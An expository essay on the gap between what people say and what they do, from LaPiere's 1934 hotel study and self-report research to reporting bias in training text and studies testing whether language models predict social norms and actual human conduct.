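# What people say, what they do, and whether AI models can learn the difference

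## How far people's words and conduct differ

The say-do gap is the difference between what people say they value, intend or do and their behaviour as recorded by an observer or a log. Social scientists have studied it for about ninety years, partly because they learn so much about people by asking them. The same problem now affects language models, which are computer programs that learn about people largely from what people have written. What these models can learn about human behaviour depends on the gap's size and causes.

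The classic demonstration is "Attitudes vs. Actions", a study published in 1934 by the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere. He had spent two years driving around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when anti-Chinese feeling ran high and federal law still shut out most Chinese immigrants. They called at 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to all of these places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92 percent) said no, and nearly all the others said it would depend on the circumstances.

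About half of the places never answered, but even if all of them had said yes, 118 of the 251 establishments would still have refused in writing, compared with one in person. LaPiere also sent the question to hotels and restaurants that the couple had never visited and got much the same answers, so the visit probably had not caused the refusals.

### Norms, self-reports and conduct

Discussions of the gap between words and conduct often conflate stated norms with self-reports. A stated norm, which psychologists call an injunctive norm, is what people say ought to be done. Kohne, Gallagher and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions*, give the example "everybody should recycle". A self-report is what people say they do, such as "I recycle every week". Conduct is what they actually do. A man who thinks everybody should recycle but admits that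 he never does has a wide gap between norm and conduct, yet his self-report is accurate. A self-report is misleading when the person recycles much less than she believes.

People also have beliefs about what everyone else does, called descriptive norms, which they form largely by watching others. Research that Kohne and colleagues cite suggests that descriptive norms influence behaviour directly, while stated norms work mainly by changing attitudes first. Someone who has heard only the stated norms of a place is missing the beliefs that influence people there more directly.

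The owners who answered LaPiere's letter said that they themselves would turn Chinese travellers away, not that hotels ought to. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) therefore class the letter as a measure of intention. They call the failure to do what one said one would do "literal inconsistency", and distinguish it from the looser case in which someone's general likes and dislikes don't show in a particular act.

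### What LaPiere measured

In 1973 the psychologist Ronald Dillehay pointed out that the person who served the couple may not have been the person who answered the letter. For example, a waitress might have seated them and the owner might have answered the letter months later. If so, the study shows very little about whether individuals act against their own word. The objection is a good one, but the result still holds for establishments. A Chinese traveller who had written ahead, or anyone else who knew the hotel trade only through its letters, would have concluded that almost nowhere would accept Chinese guests, and would have been wrong about almost every establishment.

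Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have commonly misread the study. They define an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. On that definition, the owners showed their attitudes in how they treated the couple, and LaPiere found a discrepancy between true attitudes and questionnaire answers. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, holds that researchers only ever infer attitudes from behaviour, so it makes no sense to ask whether the two agree. LaPiere was also wary of the word, and wrote that a social attitude is seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation". Much of this is a disagreement about the meaning of "attitude", and it doesn't change the practical finding. Answering a questionnaire and serving guests are both behaviour, and the owners' answers were a poor guide to whether they served the couple.

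The two halves of the study also don't match, because the letter concerned Chinese people in general, while the clerk at the desk saw two particular guests with a Stanford sociologist. LaPiere himself attributed their good reception to things like neat clothes and a smile. Ajzen and colleagues treat the letter and the visit as concerning the same action, which seems generous. Later researchers found that this kind of difference, between a whole category of people and particular members of it, matters a great deal.

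### General attitudes and specific acts

In 1937 Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester and then let them mark their own tests. He found virtually no correlation between what they thought of cheating and how much they cheated. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall in exact step.) By the late 1960s researchers had reported at least 45 such studies. When the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the field in 1969, he found correlations rarely above .30 and often near 0, and he came close to telling his colleagues to give up on attitudes.

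Many early studies of attitudes and behaviour asked about one thing and measured another. Two people may be equally fond of their church, but one gives money while the other organises the picnic. A researcher who asks both about the church and then counts only donations will wrongly conclude that the second person's attitude did not show in their conduct. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility says that the attitude and the behaviour measured should match in action, target, context and time. To predict whether people will enrol in a course at the local college next term, researchers should ask what they think of doing exactly that.

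Following the rule makes a large difference. Ajzen and colleagues report a 1995 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which Kraus gathered eight studies that varied the match and held everything else constant. Attitudes to the specific behaviour correlated .54 with that behaviour, while general attitudes correlated .13. General attitudes predict general patterns of behaviour better than they predict single acts. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen gave people several questionnaires about their attitudes to religion and a list of 100 religious activities. The attitudes were mostly poor predictors of any single activity, but they correlated between .61 and .71 with the total across all 100.

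Several of these encouraging numbers are based on people's own reports of their behavior. The people in the religion study ticked off which of the 100 things they did, and nobody watched them. Much of the research that Ajzen and colleagues cite on contraception, exercise and drug use also relies on self-reports. Such studies compare two statements from the same person, and someone who wants to seem devout or fit can skew both in the same direction.

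A 1982 experiment by Sivacek and Crano came closer to measuring conduct. They asked students about a proposed exam that everyone would have to pass to graduate, then recorded who signed a petition against it and who volunteered to help the campaign. Their third measure, hours of help pledged, was again only a promise. Attitudes correlated between .34 and .43 with the single actions and .60 with the three measures combined. Among the third of students with the most to lose from the exam, the correlations with single actions were between .60 and .74. Wicker was therefore too pessimistic, since what people say predicts what they do moderately well when the question is specific or the matter affects them personally.

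### Self-reports against records

Phones have made it much easier to check what people say they do, because the device keeps a log. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had collected both people's estimates of their digital media use and logs of it. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, with about 52,000 participants, the correlation between estimate and log was .38. The estimates therefore accounted for about 14 percent (.38 squared) of the variation between people in logged use. Questionnaires on "problematic" use, which researchers often treat as a sign of heavy use, had a weaker correlation with logged use, at .25.

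A correlation shows whether the people who report more also do more, but not whether the amounts they report are right. The estimates also did badly on accuracy. Parry and colleagues compared the average estimate with the average log in 49 comparisons, and the two were within 5 percent of each other in only three. Participants overestimated in 23 comparisons and underestimated in 23. The pooled ratio of reported to logged use was 1.21, but the confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so it is unclear whether people in general overestimate or underestimate their use.

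People both overestimate and underestimate their social media use. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported spending an average of 146 minutes a day on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Snapchat, but their logs showed 102. Women overestimated by 58 minutes and men by 22. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app on the phones of 495 adolescents recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents had estimated 1.44 hours when asked about the past year, and they estimated 1.63 when asked again after the tracking. The second average is almost exact, but individual overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out.

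Parry and colleagues regard logs as the better measure, but warn that some tracking tools count an app running in the background as use, and that people may change their habits when they know about the tracking. These faults seem unlikely to explain a correlation as low as .38.

In 2005 the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared employers' survey answers about hiring a hypothetical applicant with a criminal record to the same employers' behaviour in an audit, in which testers apply for real jobs and researchers count who gets called back. Most employers said they would consider a young black man with a record, but few called one back. Those who said they would consider him were no more likely to call than those who said they would not. Other scholars have often cited this as proof that surveys cannot measure real behaviour.

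That second finding is weaker than it looks. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, reanalysed the data and found that the study was too small to detect even a strong association. When one of the groups being compared is small and callbacks are rare, a few more or fewer callbacks can change the result. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable different strengths of association are given the data, and it could not rule out a strong association either.

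Their reanalysis does not change the first finding. Employers as a group can overstate their willingness even if the more willing ones still express it more often than the reluctant ones. If so, a forecaster could correct for the overstatement and keep using the survey. This correction would not help predict who would call if the answers carried no information about that.

### Why the two come apart

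Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, explains less of the gap between words and conduct than is often assumed. It fits some findings. Americans report going to church about twice as often as they go, and people in dietary studies report eating less than they eat, and both errors make them look better. For decades psychologists tried to get around the bias with disguised questions and with bodily measures that people cannot easily control, such as sweating palms. But according to Ajzen and colleagues, the few studies that checked found that plain questions predicted behaviour better than disguised ones. The bias also does not fit easily with the phone studies, where people over-reported as often as they under-reported.

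Those errors look more like a failure of self-knowledge. People do not remember each of the forty times they glanced at a phone yesterday. Parry and colleagues note that memory is worst for frequent acts that are part of other activities, and that people often use several media at once or for only a few seconds at a time. A respondent who cannot recall the acts instead reports a belief about what they usually do. Errors in that belief may not be random. In several studies the size of the error varied with how much the person used their devices, and in one it varied with the person's well-being.

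Words and conduct can also differ because acting has consequences that answering a question does not. An owner who turns a guest away by letter loses almost nothing, but turning one away in the lobby loses a sale and may cause a scene. Similarly, an employer risks nothing by telling a survey-taker that they would hire a former prisoner, but actually hiring one feels like a risk. LaPiere's owners behaved better than they said they would and the employers behaved worse, so a rule of thumb such as "people are less kind than they claim" can't account for both.

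What people say about something predicts their behavior better when they have direct experience of it. Regan and Fazio showed this in 1977 with intellectual puzzles. Some participants read descriptions of five types of puzzle and saw solved examples, while others worked on the puzzles themselves. All participants rated how interesting they found each type, then had fifteen minutes to play with whichever they liked. Stated interest correlated above .50 with the choices of those who had tried the puzzles, but only about .20 for those who had read about them.

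People also act under pressure from the situation that they don't feel when filling in a form. Ajzen and colleagues describe a modern variation on LaPiere's study by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson, who in 2012 asked bed-and-breakfast owners for a honeymoon room. When the request came by email, owners refused or ignored men in same-sex couples more often than men in heterosexual ones, but there was no such difference for women. When the researchers telephoned a different set of establishments, all of them accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. An emailed refusal is also conduct, so the study doesn't strictly compare words with deeds, but it suggests that much of LaPiere's result could come from the difference between replying on paper and replying to a person who is waiting for an answer. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 466 results, Wallace and colleagues found that attitudes predicted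 behaviour less well where social pressure to act was strong, and also where the act was difficult. Knowing that they are being filmed also puts pressure on people and changes how they behave.

### What a language model learns from

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers collect an enormous quantity of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then checks which token did come next and computes a penalty, called the loss:

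loss = −log *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Repeating this over trillions of tokens makes the predictions very good. To turn the model into a useful assistant, developers then train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, but most of its knowledge of the world comes from the first stage.

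A program cannot predict text well without learning a great deal about what the text describes. To continue a story about a dinner party, it needs some representation of how dinner parties go. But its training loss depends only on the text, and the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in that text. If a model learned about American hotels only from the 128 replies LaPiere received, training would push it towards a 92 percent probability of "no". That would be the best possible prediction of the replies but a very poor forecast of what happens when a Chinese couple walks in, since the real rate of refusal was one in 251, or 0.4 percent. More letters of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the letters correctly.

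Real training text is far more varied than that. It includes LaPiere's own paper, along with diaries, court records, gossip and many novels in which people do the opposite of what they say. A model can learn from this text that people's words and conduct differ, and roughly by how much in the cases somebody measured. But it can learn about conduct only where somebody wrote it down, and people write about some things far more often than those things happen. Researchers call this mismatch reporting bias.

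## How conduct is filtered on its way into text

Before an act can appear in a text, somebody has to perform it and somebody has to write it down. Suppose that people perform an act with frequency *f*, and that any one performance gets into writing with probability *r*. The expected number of mentions is then *f* × *r*, and act *i* receives this share of all mentions:

share of mentions = *f*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

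The sum runs over every act that people perform. If *r* were the same for all of them, it would cancel out, and acts would appear in text in their true proportions. But *r* varies enormously between acts, and this variation produces reporting bias.

In an imaginary town, people tie their shoelaces a million times a year, and one time in 100,000 somebody mentions it in writing, which makes 10 mentions. The town also has 20 burglaries a year, and the local paper reports half of them, which makes another 10. A newcomer who knew the town only from its writing would think the two were equally common, though tying shoelaces is 50,000 times as common as burglary. Ten years of the same writing would supply 100 mentions of each and leave the newcomer with the same wrong conclusion. To recover the real frequencies, the newcomer would have to divide each count by its *r*, the fraction of events that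 get written about, which can't be worked out from the counts alone.

Real text also misrepresents how often people do things. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Even "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" together appeared only 1.9 million times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". But "spoke" and "laughed" each appeared more often than "murdered", so frequent acts aren't always rare in writing.

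The true frequency of most acts is hard to find, even when it is obvious that one act, such as breathing, is more common than another, such as murder. Traffic accidents are an exception. Gordon and Van Durme compared American crash figures for 2006 with the number of times each kind of crash appeared in the web text. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Share of crashes | Mentions | Share of mentions |
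|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 1,748,832 | 66.7% |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 269,158 | 10.3% |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 0.002% | 603,933 | 23.0% |

Dividing mentions by crashes gives a rough idea of *r*. There were about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and 0.4 for each car crash, or about 18,000 times as many for plane crashes. These are not true probabilities, because one crash can produce thousands of mentions and the web text also covers other years and countries. But the way mentions were counted is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

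The usual explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that cooperative speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. They therefore leave out what listeners already know or can work out. For example, nobody reports paying for a book and then owning it. Gordon and Van Durme add that people write about what interests them, whether or not readers could have predicted it. No reader would already know about a scratch on a stranger's arm, but it is too trivial to mention. A report on a forest fire will list the homes destroyed, even if their destruction was predictable, but will probably not mention what happened to the chipmunks.

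### Whether larger models correct the bias

Early language models mostly copied the bias and sometimes made it worse. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, used American statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things, from blinking to dying. They compared these estimates with counts from web text and with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to the same events. The KL divergence from the estimated frequencies, which would be zero for a perfect match, was 2.94 for the web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. The models were more accurate than the web counts for some everyday acts, such as eating, but exaggerated rare events even more. BERT overestimated dying, possibly because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

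Colours became the standard test because researchers can easily check them. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", since readers assume that a banana is yellow unless told otherwise. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour word that most often came before the object's name in the books gave the right answer 43.9 percent of the time. The best text-trained model was right 42.9 percent of the time. Models that had also learned from images showed the bias too, but less strongly. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues extended the tests to shape, material and size, and found that larger models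 did no better than smaller ones.

But most of the models in these studies had only a few hundred million parameters. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test on models with up to 540 billion parameters. After five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 named the right colour for 82.3 percent of the single-colour objects, and Google's largest PaLM model for 80.8 percent. The smallest PaLM scored 53 percent. As the PaLM models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgements and further from the book counts, so the largest ones cannot simply have been repeating the colour word that most often appears next to "banana".

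Liu and colleagues caution that the book counts covered only phrases of two or three words, and that a longer passage may well state an object's typical colour. A model may also learn that a sentence beginning "most bananas" will go on to describe ordinary bananas. In either case, the answer was in the text, but not in the short phrases the researchers counted.

Results are more mixed for events, which are closer to human conduct than fruit is. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested which sentence in a pair each of five models rated as more probable. When one sentence described something impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher, the models rated the sensible version higher in 93 to 98 percent of pairs. When one described something merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, they did so in 74 to 84 percent, compared with 95 percent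 for people. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of people. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one reason, since writers over-report unlikely events, which therefore appear often in training text, while impossible events hardly ever do. The weaker result matters more for the say-do gap, because questions about conduct, such as whether a hotel owner will turn a guest away, are almost always about what is likely rather than what is possible.

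However, the probability a model assigns to a sentence is an imperfect guide to what the model has learned about the event. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 models on pairs of possible and impossible sentences in which only the impossible one contained a word that suited the topic. All 35 performed at or below chance, often giving a higher probability to a car that "was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to one ticketed by an explorer. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The association between brakes and cars can outweigh the absurdity of the event.

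In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked instead at the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a sentence. They found that these numbers differed consistently between probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. In models with at least two billion parameters, sorting sentences by these differences was at least as accurate as sorting them by the probability the model assigned, and sometimes far more accurate, even on deliberately misleading pairs. A model can therefore have learned that an event is unlikely and still assign a high probability to a sentence describing it, because the words go well together.

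### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found that reporting bias persists in vision-language models, which take images together with text, even when the models are large, though the colour results might suggest otherwise. These models learn much of what they know from captions, and someone who posts a photograph of a crowd at a match will write that they are at the game, not that 37 people are standing behind a field. Captions also rarely mention what is to the left of what, what will happen next, or what is absent from the picture.

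Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions for words such as "left of", "before" and "not", then checked samples by hand to discard false matches like "jeans under $25". In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images with text from the web, an estimated 0.1 percent of captions described a spatial relation, 0.1 percent expressed negation, 0.2 percent described a relation in time and 1.7 percent involved counting. For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent.

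In multiple-choice tests of the corresponding skills, models trained on openly available data scored 54 points lower on average than people, who answered perfectly. Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, that differed in size and amount of training. More computing power did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning and barely improved negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

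The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The scaling results come from one family of models, OpenCLIP, and some of its failures may be due to how it learns. If "dog" and "sofa" are enough to pick out the right caption, OpenCLIP can ignore "left of" even when the caption includes it. The best commercial models in the study did far better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6 percent on spatial questions and 97 percent on temporal ones, though only 64.7 percent on negation. Those models date from 2024, so current ones may do better still. But these scores don't show that increasing model size fixed the problem. Qwen2-VL, with only seven billion parameters, scored 98.3 percent on the spatial test, and neither its developers nor those of the commercial models have published enough about their training data to explain the results.

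The strongest evidence that people's habits are to blame comes from an experiment in which Kamath and colleagues had people write captions for the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets. COCO's instructions asked for none of the four kinds of information, while those of LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for counts and positions. The researchers wrote the fourth set, which asked for all four kinds. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

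| What the caption mentions | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where things are | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| How many there are | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| What is absent | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| What comes before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People can describe what is absent or what comes next, but they seldom do so unless asked. When writers following COCO's instructions had to produce captions of at least 50 words, they roughly doubled their counting and spatial descriptions but still included nothing about absence or time.

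Whether better captions produce better models is less certain. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaVA model on about 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent. The gain is small, but it came from changing the data rather than the model's size.

These findings are compatible with the colour studies. Writers seldom state that bananas are yellow, but some do, and a large model can pick up the fact from scattered passages. Colour words are also easy to apply to new objects, since black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour. "Before" is harder, because the moments before a football match look nothing like the moments before an exam, so a model needs many pictures labelled with the right words. A model could also answer the colour test from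 a stored fact, whereas the caption tests required it to apply a skill to a new picture.

The formula shows why more data can solve the problem when *r* is low but not when it is zero. Doubling a collection of text doubles the number of mentions of everything in it, so a few useful passages can become many, but only if the collection has some to begin with.

### The filter in social life

Gordon and Van Durme point out that fully measuring reporting bias would require real-world frequencies, and nobody has collected these for most social conduct. The claims below are therefore inferred from the formula, not measured.

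Routine conduct should have a low *r* for Grice's reason. When people glance at their phones while a colleague is talking, nobody records it in the minutes because everybody knows that people do this. People also rarely mention what everyone present can see. Friends at dinner don't tell one another who is sitting where or who has just rolled her eyes.

Embarrassing conduct often goes unreported because the only person who could report it has a good reason not to. A man who leaves a public toilet without washing his hands, for example, is unlikely to tell anybody. Readers don't know about such conduct and would often like to, so Grice's account and readers' interest would otherwise both lead us to expect people to write about it constantly.

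People write rules down again and again, by contrast. Instructions to wash your hands appear on signs in restaurant toilets, on school posters, and in training manuals and health leaflets. They are for people who don't yet follow the rule, so they stay useful even when repeated often.

In a hypothetical office, 20 people each use one mug a day for 250 working days. They wash 4,000 of the 5,000 mugs and leave the rest in the sink. Over the year, the office manager puts up a sign, sends 12 reminders about washing up, and receives six angry emails about dirty mugs. Nobody writes about the clean mugs or records that 80 percent get washed. Someone who took the reminders as a description of what the staff do would conclude that they wash every mug, while someone who counted only the reports of conduct would conclude that they never wash any.

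Rules therefore make people look better than they are and complaints make them look worse, while the ordinary mixture of good and bad conduct is seldom recorded. A careful reader of the office emails could still get closer to the truth, because 12 reminders about a rule suggest that not everyone obeys it. Gordon and Van Durme describe a similar inference, in which a writer's mention of a tree without branches suggests that trees usually have them.

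Model developers add another filter when they choose what to train on. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection of mainly Dutch text whose builders favoured curated and moderated sources. They left out material from places like Reddit because, without thorough filtering, it may contain a lot of discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinion, though they acknowledge that such sources are rich in information about the world. That is a reasonable choice for a public model, but forums are also where people describe, often anonymously, things they would not put their names to. Removing them probably lowers *r* most for the conduct that was already least likely to reach text.

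### Whether text holds only norms

Evidence on reporting bias shows that text records both norms and breaches of them, so a model trained on text can learn more than how people are supposed to behave. Writers over-report breaches that are serious or annoying enough. Web text mentions murder more often than breathing, although few norms are stronger than the one against murder, and people write about being late far more than about being on time.

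Other kinds of writing cover less dramatic behaviour. Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to vary by genre, so that a sports page and a business paper will exaggerate different things. One kind of text may then fill a gap in another. Gossip is largely about people who did not do what they should have done, and much of it is now written. Court records set down what witnesses say people did, often in detail that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Diaries can show both what a person meant to do and what they did. In the 1660s Samuel Pepys wrote down his vows to give up wine and plays, and also the occasions when he broke them.

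Fiction is weaker evidence because its events never happened, but a novelist or playwright has to make them believable. Gordon and Van Durme note that a system can draw general knowledge even from realistic fiction. The hypocrite is also one of fiction's oldest characters. Molière's Tartuffe preaches piety while trying to seduce his host's wife, and the play would make no sense to an audience that had never noticed such behavior.

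Most of these sources lack a denominator. A court archive contains the thefts that led to a prosecution, but not the number of customers who paid. Pepys's diary gives a good idea of how often he broke his vows, but very little idea of how often other Londoners broke theirs. A model can learn from such writing that people steal from shops and break their vows, and a good deal about how and why, but not how many people do.

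Some social science studies do report denominators. LaPiere, for example, gave the number of places visited as well as the number of refusals. But researchers have measured few kinds of conduct this way, and their figures come from particular places and years.

Everything else leaves indirect traces in text. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, although the writer didn't intend to report that. In 2012 Gordon and Schubert used simple textual patterns to sort ordinary events, such as eating a sandwich or getting married, by how often people do them. A large language model can draw on far more patterns than anyone could list by hand, and some of them directly concern the difference between what people say and what they do. For example, someone who writes "I actually read the terms and conditions" implies that most people tick the box without reading them.

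Traces like these depend on conduct that people share and don't much mind admitting. If nobody witnessed an act and the person who did it never mentions it, even indirectly, *r* is zero, and collecting more text won't give a model any record of it.

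## What language models know about norms and about conduct

Since text covers norms better than conduct, a model trained on it should be more accurate about what people approve of than about what they do. Researchers have tested both, usually by asking a finished model questions and comparing its answers with data from people. A model that researchers only prompt in this way is an asked model, while a grounded model has had further training on records of behaviour.

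### Predicting what people find appropriate

Models predict everyday norms very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 555 Americans. The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, which also makes 555 scenarios. Each participant rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario, repeated this five times, and averaged the answers.

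The researchers scored each model and participant by how far their ratings were, on average, from the group's average. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, which makes it harder to match an average such as 6.4, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates and compared again.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat after rounding |
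|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favors the models, because only they had to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own. A man who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would rate it highly even if he knew that most people disagreed, and his answer would count as an error. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are largely people's estimates of a shared standard, which is plausible for belching in church but less so for flirting in class. They agree that a future study should give people the same task as the models, and people would probably do much better at it. Still, an average error of less than one point is small whatever task the participants had, and GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91 percent of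 the variation between scenarios.

The study also does not quite support the researchers' conclusion that language alone is enough to learn norms. All four models accept images as well as text, so pictures may have contributed.

The models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with correlations between .29 and .60. All four overrated the appropriateness of kissing at the movies by 1.5 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films show plenty of couples kissing in cinemas but rarely show the annoyance of the people behind them, which would be a case of reporting bias. All four also underrated mumbling at the movies. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but it is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three of the four underrated reading in church, perhaps because the phrase suggested a private book rather than a hymn or a prayer.

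This study covers only stated norms. Participants rated how appropriate it is to kiss at the movies, but no one measured how often people do.

### Telling what is right from what people do

A model could do well on such a test and still assume that people follow the norms it has learned. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that can detect this assumption, because the researchers asked the same models three questions about the same situations. In each situation, someone witnesses a crime. The researchers varied the crime (assault, fraud or burglary), its severity and how close the witness is to the culprit, from stranger to family member. They asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would. Six models answered 1,296 of these questions with a yes or no and a reason.

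The models clearly distinguished between what people should do and what they actually do. They almost always answered that reporting was right, with a median above 90 percent for every model, but answered only about half the time that people do report. They gave this second answer less often the closer the culprit was to the witness. For example, when the witness's best friend had broken into a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right because the crime was serious, but that people don't report in this situation, mainly out of loyalty.

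When asked what they would do themselves, the models answered much as they had about what is right, choosing to report in more than 90 percent of cases on average. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model asked "Do you report it?" may be describing how an AI assistant should act, and it wasn't asked to answer as a typical person would. But it is a mistake to use the model's choices as a stand-in for people's.

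The "half" in these results is a share of the questions, not of people. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so one that predicted 60 percent of witnesses would report a neighbour's fraud had to answer "yes", and one that predicted 40 percent had to answer "no". The experiment therefore shows that the models predict people will break the norm, and roughly when, but not how many people they predict will break it.

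It also leaves open whether the predictions are correct. The general pattern is plausible, since research on human witnesses has also found that they report severe crimes more often, and friends and relatives less often. The researchers had four people judge whether the crime *should* be reported in 80 of the cases. The models' answers correlated strongly with theirs, but this comparison concerns norms rather than conduct. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say how closely the predictions follow real behaviour.

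Not every model predicts that people will fall short, either. The researchers gave the same questions to four versions of OLMo, an open model family, that differed in size and later training. The versions ranged from predicting that people would report in 11 percent of cases to predicting it in 78 percent. One version predicted that people would report in 75 percent of cases but judged reporting to be right in 58 percent.

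Models' stated values also predict their choices poorly. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu et al., 2025) introduced the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, which pairs a question about an opinion or value with a question about what to do in a concrete situation where it applies. Mismatched answers were common across the models tested. Training a model to change its answers to one kind of question had weak and unpredictable effects on its answers to the other. The "deeds" in this test are also written answers, so the test resembles the studies that compare two statements from the same person.

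### Predictions checked against real choices

The dictator game is a better test of predictions of conduct, because economists have recorded what people do in it, often with real money. One player, the "dictator", receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. For *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) collected the instructions for 108 such experiments from 12 countries. They gave each set of instructions to GPT-4, told it to imagine 1,000 people from the experiment's country, and asked how many would make each choice.

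In the 94 experiments with the standard rules, people gave away 30.6 percent of the money on average. GPT-4 predicted 42.4 percent, and its estimate was too high in 74 of the 94. For 41 experiments the researchers could also compare how many people gave nothing, half or everything.

| Amount given | People who gave it | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
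| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that these three choices would be the most popular, but it greatly overestimated how many people would be generous. It made the same mistake when the rules also let dictators take money from the other player. It correctly predicted that fewer people would give under these rules, but it still expected dictators to give more than they took, and the opposite happened.

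GPT-4 is several generations old, and its errors don't show how a current model would do. But they are still relevant to whether models lack knowledge of conduct or have it and fail to express it, because the right answer in this case had already been published. A meta-analysis by Engel had pooled 616 dictator-game experiments and found that people gave 28.3 percent on average. GPT-4's training text very probably included papers with figures like that, so a lack of written evidence probably doesn't explain its errors. Capraro and colleagues suggest that the training text as a whole may portray people too favorably, or that later training on human ratings may have taught GPT-4 to do so. They could not tell from the outside which explanation was right.

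Newer and broader tests also find that models predict people only moderately well. In *SimBench* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues combined 20 datasets, on subjects from moral decisions to economic choices, and had models predict what share of a group would choose each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than assuming all answers are equally popular. The best model scored 40.8. But many of the datasets are surveys, so the score mixes predictions of what people say with predictions of what they do.

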